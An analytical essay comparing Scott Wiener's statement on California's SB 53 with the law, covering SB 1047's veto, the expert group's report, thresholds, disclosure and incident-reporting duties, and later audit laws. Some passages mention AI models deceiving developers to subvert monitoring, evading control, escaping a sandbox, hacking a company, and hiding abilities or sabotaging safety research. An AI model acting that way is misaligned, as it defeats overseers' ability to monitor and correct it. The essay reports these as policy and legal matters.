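# Scott Wiener's September 2025 statement on the signing of California SB 53, compared with the law

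## What the statement says and how the law came about

On 29 September 2025, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, issued a press release about SB 53, a bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that day. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Act), as the bill is called, is a California law on the risks of the most powerful AI models. It works mainly through disclosure. The biggest companies that build such models must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and developers must report certain safety incidents to the state. Exactly a year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill of Wiener's, and asked a panel of experts what California should do instead. Wiener presents SB 53 as putting the panel's advice into law.

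In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Governor Newsom Signs Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Law* (2025) (the signing statement, from here on), Wiener makes seven claims about the Act:

1. It enacts the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom convened.
2. It builds on that group's "trust, but verify" approach.
3. The largest AI companies must publicly disclose their safety and security protocols.
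4. They must report the most critical safety incidents.
5. Whistleblowers at leading AI labs get legal protection.
6. The Act creates CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for startups and researchers.
7. Its transparency requirements for safety plans are the first in the nation.

Wiener, who had been on much worse terms with Newsom a year earlier, also thanks him for setting up the expert group, for helping to improve the bill and for signing it. The Office of the Governor of California included the same thanks in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

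### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have required developers to take specific safety measures, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to describe their own practices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised SB 1047 in its analysis of SB 53. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to put safety protocols in place, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards and updated the list of covered models by regulation.

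For a first offence, the penalty under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of what the developer spent on computing to train the model, and for later offences 30%. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have started at about $10 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general would have received developers' safety plans and could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. SB 1047 also contained whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, both of which Wiener later brought back.

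Besides the cost test, SB 1047 had a technical test, which SB 53 keeps: 10^26 computing operations, counted over the whole of a model's training. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. (The committee's analysis mistakenly adds "per second" to the SB 1047 figure, which would make it a measure of how fast a machine runs.) A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and a hundred thousand such chips, working together without losses, would need under twelve days. The count measures how much computation went into a model. It is only loosely related to what the model can do, and it does not show what people use the model for.

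That gap was Newsom's main complaint. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and quantity of computation at all, or on a system's actual risks. He argued that by covering only the biggest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. The committee's analysis also quotes at length two further objections. Newsom wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He also objected that it did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and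 wrote that the state must adopt safety protocols.

The first of these objections applies to SB 53 about as well as it did to SB 1047. The Act keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model still falls outside it. In September 2025, three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a version of this argument in a letter that the California State Assembly (2025) reproduced in its floor analysis. They argued that the bill should be based on the risk of the model, not the size of the developer. Newsom signed it anyway. I think the weight of the duties mattered more in his two decisions than the position of the threshold, though the veto message does not put it that way.

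In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the 2024 veto of SB 1047 a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" and wrote that "we are all less safe as a result." He dismissed the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis as "patently absurd" and complained that Newsom's office had offered its criticisms only once it was too late to change the bill. In his 2025 statement, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation," the cooperation he had found lacking in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored the new law to win Newsom's support.

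### The expert group

Wiener's office told the origin of the group in a release of mid-September 2025, when SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's decision. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group) in September 2024, after the veto, and asked it to help the state "develop workable guardrails for deploying GenAI," meaning AI that generates text, images and the like. Three people led it:

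- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's college for computing and data science

The Working Group published its final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. Wiener's office conceded in the same September release that the report "does not endorse specific legislation."

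### How SB 53 grew and shrank

The history of Wiener's bill in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) begins on 7 January 2025, more than five months before the Report came out. The bill had two parts when a Senate committee analysed it in March, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and both had been in SB 1047. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces that analysis, in which Wiener's office justified the bill by saying that the new administration in Washington was "shredding the guardrails" on AI. The committee had received no letters of opposition. FastDemocracy's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the bill's title was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" on 2 July.

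The bill's transparency rules date from amendments on 8 and 17 July, when Wiener and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added requirements to publish safety protocols, report critical incidents and, from 2030, undergo yearly third-party audits. In its July analysis, the committee expressly tied the audits to the Working Group's recommendations. The timing matters for Wiener's first claim because the disclosure and incident rules were added within weeks of the Report and could well have come from it, while the whistleblower and CalCompute provisions are older than the Working Group.

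Amendments on 5 September, a week before the final votes, narrowed the bill. The California State Assembly's floor analysis lists thirteen changes. The amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, and lowered the maximum penalty. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology would advise the Legislature each year on whether to change the definitions.

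The privacy committee wrote that these and other changes were meant to "address opposition concerns." Wiener's thanks suggest that Newsom's staff helped shape some of them. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, supported the amended bill and contrasted it favourably with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce and its two allies acknowledged improvements but still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

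### Was the vote bipartisan?

Wiener writes in the signing statement that the law passed the Legislature "in a bipartisan vote." The vote that appears to support this most strongly, the Senate's 37-0 on 28 May, was on the spring version of the bill, which contained whistleblower and CalCompute provisions but no duty to publish anything about safety. The names listed in Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) show that all ten Republican senators voted for that version.

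The Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to seven, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) for 12 September, which lists the votes by name. The Senate's analysts give 45-7 but note that the roll call was not yet available. They probably copied a running count before the last members had voted, since their seven noes match the journal's.

Party-line votes in the same journal indicate which members were Republicans. Four Republicans voted for SB 53: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. All seven no votes came from Republicans, and the party's other nine Assembly members did not vote. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29-8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The Senate had 30 Democrats, so all 29 yes votes could have come from them.

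"Bipartisan" is accurate for the final bill because of four Assembly votes. Wiener's office has used the word generously before. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, also called SB 1047's 29-9 passage through the Senate bipartisan.

Wiener also writes that the US Senate voted 99-1 "weeks ago" to strip from President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" provisions that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The vote took place on 1 July, 90 days before the signing, so "weeks ago" is literally true, but most readers would take it to mean something more recent. Wiener adds that SB 53 "builds on this vote for accountability." The senators left the states free to legislate but took no position on whether a law like California's was a good idea.

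### Who the Act covers

The Act defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

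Revenue is a rough guide to size in this industry. A startup with billions in investment but few sales stays in the lower tier however large its models are, while a small lab with a high-revenue parent company falls in the upper tier. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027.

In the signing statement, Wiener mentions only "the largest AI companies." That description fits the duty to publish a safety framework, which applies only to large frontier developers. It is too narrow for incident reporting and the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, which both apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis.

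## Does the law enact the expert group's recommendations?

Only in part. The Act adopts most of what the Working Group advised on disclosing safety practices and reporting incidents. It leaves out the independent checks that the group considered necessary, and it decides which companies carry the heavier duties by a kind of test that the group warned against. Wiener's wording is also loose in a simpler way, because the Working Group endorsed no bill, as the senator's own office had conceded. Writing for the group, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, offer eight principles, which in short are:

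1. Regulation should be targeted, and should balance AI's benefits against its material risks.
2. Policymakers should draw on modelling, simulations and historical cases as well as on harms that have already happened.
3. Early choices matter, because they shape what is possible later.
4. Policy should protect consumers while using the industry's expertise and recognising good safety practice.
5. Greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust, as part of a "trust but verify" approach.
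6. Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information are the key means of increasing transparency.
7. A system for reporting adverse events lets governments monitor what happens after a model's release.
8. The thresholds that decide who must comply should fit the purpose of the policy, and policymakers should be able to change them.

Principles 1 to 4 are so general that almost any moderate law could be said to follow them. Principles 5 to 8 are specific enough to compare with the Act. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy describes all eight as a package, which makes it harder to defend a law that enacts some of them and drops others.

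### Why the Working Group wanted verification

Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers know the most about their own models, but they want outsiders to be able to check developers' claims. They support this with examples from the tobacco and energy industries. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on each pack, which is what the companies had lobbied for. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is insufficient without independent verification.

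The two cases support that conclusion less strongly than the Report suggests. Independent scientists had reached the same findings about smoking and the climate as the companies had, yet the companies still obscured them. But those scientists did not need a company's permission to study smokers or the atmosphere, while outside researchers often need permission to test an AI model. Some people who commented on a draft of the Report also objected to the comparison on the grounds that AI companies already publish much more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did. The Report states that the comparison is not meant to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

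Bommasani and colleagues' main argument for third-party assessment applies even to developers acting in good faith. A developer can disclose only what it knows, and they think developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. Outside evaluators are far more numerous than a company's own testers, come from more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial tie to the company. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish these third parties from contractors hired by the developer, which they call second parties.

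The expert group sees lack of permission as the main obstacle to safety research by outsiders. Most major models are open to the public in some form, but companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so a researcher who looks for flaws risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", legal protection like that given to cybersecurity testers. The group supports this idea. It also wants a system for reporting flaws to every company affected, since a trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others. The group does not explicitly propose compulsory audits, but it mentions third-party auditing with approval several times.

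### What the Act took up and what it left out

| What the Working Group advised | What the Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices, risks and mitigations | Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and risk summaries with each new model | Taken up |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report; members of the public may | Taken up |
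| Consider protecting staff who report dangers as well as lawbreaking | Covers both, but only for employees who work on critical safety risks | Taken up for some staff |
| Disclose how much access outside testers had and how independent they were | Large frontier developers summarise how far third parties were involved | Narrowed |
| Make thresholds easy to update | The Department of Technology advises the Legislature every year | Narrowed |
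| Avoid generic company-size thresholds, and use computing only as a first filter | Computing alone for the lighter duties, computing plus revenue for the heavier ones | Contrary to the advice |
| Verify companies' claims independently | No duty to undergo outside assessment | Left out |
| Protect outside safety researchers from bans and lawsuits | No such protection | Left out |
| Disclose where training data comes from and how people use the models | No such duty, though an earlier California law covers some training data | Left out |

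The table omits CalCompute because the Working Group did not recommend it. Bommasani and colleagues mention public funding for AI research and researchers' lack of computing power only when they summarise outside comments on topics beyond the Report's scope. In the signing statement, Wiener lists CalCompute, which dates from SB 1047, separately from the group's advice, so he does not quite claim that the group recommended it.

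### The audits

The bill included independent audits for less than two months. In its July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had not addressed auditing, "a key element" of the expert group's report. New York's legislature had just included yearly audits in a similar bill, the RAISE Act. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and Wiener agreed to add audits.

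From 2030, large developers would have had to submit their safety protocols to an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have received whatever information it needed to judge whether the company was following its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to assess compliance. The company would have kept the full audit report and sent a high-level summary to the attorney general within 30 days, for inclusion in an annual public report. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced civil penalties too.

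The late start was a response to objections from people who commented on the Working Group's draft. They had pointed out that AI auditing was an immature field with no agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The committee thought government could help create a market for audits by promising auditors customers, and that four years would give auditors enough time to prepare.

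The amendments of 5 September removed the audit requirement, although the committee acknowledged in its second analysis that the audits had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The committee also changed its overall description of the bill, from one that incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the Working Group in July to one that incorporated "some of the Working Group's recommendations" in September.

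The bill also lost some less conspicuous provisions about outside testing. Under the July version, a company that used outside assessors would have had to publish how much access they had before release, whether they were independent, and how it had limited what they could say. Bommasani and colleagues call for nearly the same details, because without them the public cannot tell how much weight to give an outside test. The company would also have had to explain how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments.

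The remaining provisions on third-party assessment require much less. A large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a model, it must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. According to the committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risk. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

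However, the audits would have fallen well short of what the Working Group described. They would have tested whether a company followed its own protocol, not whether its models were dangerous. An auditor paid by the company would also have been closer to the Report's second parties than to the independent researchers whom the Working Group wanted to protect. Protecting those researchers would have cost the state little and would not have had to wait until 2030 for an auditing industry to develop. The lack of such protection in the Act is therefore harder to explain than the loss of the audits.

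### Company size as a test

The Working Group's advice on thresholds is more complicated than either side in the dispute over SB 53 made it sound. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold, which measure:

- the developer, for example by number of employees or revenue
- the cost of the model, for example in computing operations
- the model itself, for example by its results on tests of dangerous abilities
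- its impact, for example by number of users

They find that test results and impact are the most promising measures for managing risk, because these are closest to the harm policymakers care about. Neither is ready for use, because experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust and developers often do not know how widely people use their models, especially if anyone can download them.

Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and the companies that run the computers may be able to confirm it. But it is a poor guide to risk, so The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises against using it alone and suggests it as a first filter that is easy to apply. The report calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". They can miss a small company with a powerful model, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek,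 and can cover very large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

In July, the committee quoted the Working Group's criticism of computing thresholds as a reason to add a second test to SB 53. It chose annual revenue above $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had recently mentioned in its own transparency proposal. But the Working Group had warned against this kind of test elsewhere in the same chapter. In September, the revenue threshold rose to $500 million.

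The California Chamber of Commerce and its two allies used this against the bill, quoting the Report's passage on company size, including its mention of DeepSeek, in the letter that the committee reproduced. They were right about the passage, but they did not mention that Bommasani and colleagues also write, a few pages earlier, that an exemption by revenue or number of employees may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups. The committee's stated aim was to spare start-ups. The letter also gives the impression that the bill exempts smaller developers entirely, but those that pass the computing threshold must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each model.

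Combining the two tests also solves one of the problems the Working Group raised. A large retailer or bank that is only trying out AI will not have trained a model with 10^26 operations, so its revenue does not matter. The problem of the small developer with a dangerous model remains. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. DeepSeek is at least as awkward an example for the computing threshold, since the Report cites one of its models as evidence that a given level of performance now takes less computing to reach.

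That makes it important to be able to change the thresholds, and the bill became weaker on this point too. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to adjust the numbers and to replace the measures altogether. Under the July version, the attorney general would have redefined "large developer" by regulation, starting by January 2027. Three of the factors the attorney general would have considered were close to the Report's own criteria: whether a developer could know before training that the law would cover it, how simple that was to determine, and whether outsiders could verify it. Even under that version, the attorney general would have needed a new law to bring in less well-resourced developers.

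Yearly advice from the Department of Technology replaced that power. The department may propose definitions that use models' capabilities, according to the committee, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. California will therefore review its thresholds regularly, as the Working Group wanted, but the Legislature must pass a new bill to adopt any change.

### How strong is Wiener's claim?

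The best argument that the law enacts the group's recommendations begins with the text of the bill. In the July draft that the committee printed, several legislative findings repeat the Working Group's principles almost word for word, and one praises the group for recommending "sound principles". The Act cites the Report on how far AI capabilities, and the catastrophic risks that could come with them, have advanced. The Working Group's three leaders, who were better placed than anyone to object if they thought Wiener had misused their work, welcomed the law when Newsom signed it.

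In its letter of support, which the committee also reproduced, Anthropic argued from the bill's substance that SB 53 puts "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure requirements. Anthropic already published the kinds of documents that the bill requires, so it had little to lose, but its argument has some force. A large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Some of the employees who would know about a breach have legal protection if they report it. Bommasani and colleagues write that protections for whistleblowers and for third-party researchers reinforce verification, and the Act provides a version of the whistleblower protections.

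Employees can expose only what someone inside the company knows. The Working Group wanted outside evaluators largely because developers miss risks in their own models, and nothing in the Act makes those risks more likely to be discovered. Disclosure duties and whistleblower protections can show that a company broke its promises, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the promises were good enough.

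The Working Group named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the key instruments of transparency. The findings in the July draft repeat that sentence without "third-party evaluations". They also repeat the principle that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, but drop the closing words about "a trust-but-verify approach". The committee left both omissions in place when it added the audits, so they may reflect careless editing more than a decision. Still, the findings already omitted third-party evaluations before the September amendments removed the audits.

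Politics probably explains some of the cuts, if Wiener tailored the bill to win Newsom's support, as Bloomberg Law reported. The cuts may still have been reasonable, since Newsom might have vetoed a bill with audits, as he did SB 1047. But if the report is right, Wiener was claiming the experts' authority for a text that he and others had also shaped around what Newsom and the industry would accept.

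### A second attempt at verification

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney says the bill "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel by establishing independent, third-party evaluations. If he is right, SB 53 had left that recommendation unenacted.

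SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a category of approved assessor called an independent verification organization. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for applicants, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, and develop procedures for suspending assessors that fall short. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A company may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Approved assessors must report every year on their methods and on funding changes that bear on their independence.

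SB 813 states that no one has to engage a verification organization or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. McNerney's release calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading about SB 813.

Companies also have less reason to volunteer than they would have had under earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes. In one early version, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption and, later, a proposed state commission on AI safety. In the final text,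 an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. That modest benefit may still persuade some companies to commission an audit.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the bill requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from then on from conducting the kinds of audits covered by the two laws. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be setting its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing.

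The two laws could help with the shortage of credible auditors, which delayed the audits in SB 53. They define an audit as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, which seems to cover whether a large frontier developer is following its frontier AI framework. California could later make such audits compulsory, and it would by then have rules for the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed in Illinois in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year.

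## What companies must publish and what they report in confidence

In the signing statement, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener writes that the largest AI companies must "publicly disclose their safety and security protocols." This is accurate but omits the stronger half of the duty, that companies must also follow what they publish. The office also writes, accurately, that companies must "report the most critical safety incidents." Those reports go in confidence to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and very few events qualify. When OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, a state official said the hack fell below the reporting threshold.

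### The frontier AI framework

Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish on its website a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
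3. reducing the risks that its assessments find
4. reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
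8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure its own staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The Act sets no safety standard of its own. A company must explain how it defines a dangerous level of ability, but it chooses that level itself, and no test result legally prevents a release. The Act also leaves open how detailed a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists this among the choices California still has to make in carrying out the law.

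The Act adds a duty to comply with published safety commitments. Before 2026, a company that quietly dropped a safety promise risked mainly bad publicity. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the Act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), by contrast, finds that the Act "merely provides disclosure of intentions." That description understates the duty to comply, but it is fair about outside verification, which the Act does not require.

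A company can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or accept the justification, and the public may be reading an outdated version for up to 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine leading AI companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. Making promises enforceable may encourage companies to weaken them, because a vague promise is harder to break.

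### The report at each release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report needs only seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers the model's risks, and most companies would publish them anyway to attract customers.

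A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third parties were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model.

Release here means making the model available for outsiders to use. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps for its own staff, however capable the model is. The company also largely determines when an update requires a new report, because its framework sets out how it decides when a model is "substantially modified."

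Companies may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Wiener's office said in its mid-September release that companies would disclose their protocols "in redacted form."

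The Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. The September 2025 amendments added this exception, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The ban is broader than the publication duties because it applies to anything a company tells the public about these risks, including in an interview or a blog post.

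### What only the state sees

Large frontier developers must send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they choose "another reasonable schedule" and notify OES in writing. The September amendments made these summaries confidential, so the public learns least about unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable.

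Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to OES within 15 days. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act adds "as required by law," so it is unclear whether this is a new duty or depends on another law that already requires disclosure.

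Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. OES or the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models of the size the law covers, so OES may have to keep that report very general to preserve anonymity.

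The Act gives less weight to the voluntary reports that the Working Group also wanted. It encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, but it does not require OES to review reports from the public. Those reports must also explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, which an outsider will seldom know. Bommasani and colleagues saw incident reporting as a way for governments to learn what happens after a model's release, but they will learn little of this from a system limited to the most serious events.

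### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on another one, that of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of these things in the incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
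- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It might also fail to cover even a multibillion-dollar cyberattack if a criminal closely directs the model throughout, because the criminal is arguably providing human oversight.

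A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

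A model's deception of its developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that can occur before anyone is harmed. The 24-hour rule is limited in the same way because it covers only critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, a developer that loses control of a model and expects it to hurt someone tomorrow doesn't have to report anything until someone is hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer.

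### Three cases

If a foreign government steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to tell OES, even though the thieves can now run the model without its safeguards and the developer cannot get it back. The theft becomes reportable if an injury later "results" from it, but the developer may have no way of finding out. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that the September amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those involving actual harm. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the duty to report hacking. The developer could still break the law by publicly claiming that its weights were secure.

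If a model acting on its own carried out a cyberattack that caused $400 million in damage, the incident would probably not be reportable unless someone was injured or the model deceived its developer. The damage is well below the $1 billion threshold, and a risk normally "materialises" when the thing people feared happens. A lawyer could argue that the attack carried a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage and that this risk materialised in part. The text does not rule out this broader reading, but adopting it would make the threshold depend on what might have happened. In its September release, Wiener's office gave "model-enabled CBRN threats, major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Most people would call a $400 million attack major, yet it is probably not reportable,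 and a threat that has harmed nobody generally isn't either.

The third case is a model caught deceiving its developer about its safeguards. In the same release, Wiener's office called the duty to report such deception "world-first." In the office's example, a developer puts controls on a model to stop it from helping to build a bioweapon. During "routine testing," the developer catches the model lying about how well those controls work. The developer would have to report the lie because it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

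Whether that is right depends on the test. The example fits if the developer was checking whether the model refuses questions about pathogens and the lie came as a surprise. The duty does not apply if the testers gave the model a motive and an opportunity to lie to see whether it would, because that evaluation was designed to elicit deception. The exception makes sense because without it, a developer that looked hard for deception would have more to report than one that did not look. But developers are also most likely to find deception in deliberate tests. The public may still learn what those tests find from the risk summaries in a large developer's transparency report.

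Many tests fall somewhere between these two. The Act does not specify whether "this behavior" means deception in general or the particular trick the model used, or how to treat a broad set of tests when only a few look for lying. The condition about risk is also unclear. In Wiener's example, the lie increases the danger, whereas under the Act it is enough that the deception "demonstrates" an increased danger, which could have been there all along. The Act does not make clear what the increase is measured against, which might be an earlier model or what the developer believed before the lie. The developer is the first to decide whether the risk has materially increased, and if it concludes that it has not, OES may never hear of the incident.

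### The comparison with Europe

Wiener's office also contrasted SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. It acknowledged that California's disclosures are "more high level" but said they are public. This contrast is broadly right for frameworks, although the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks where that is needed to manage the risks. The contrast does not hold for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which California keeps confidential.

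The "world-first" claim is stronger, because the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its harmful results, such as a death or serious damage to property, while California's deception provision requires no harm. Several American states have followed California on publication. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and cites laws or bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

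### GPT-5.3-Codex and the duty to comply

The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first OpenAI model rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

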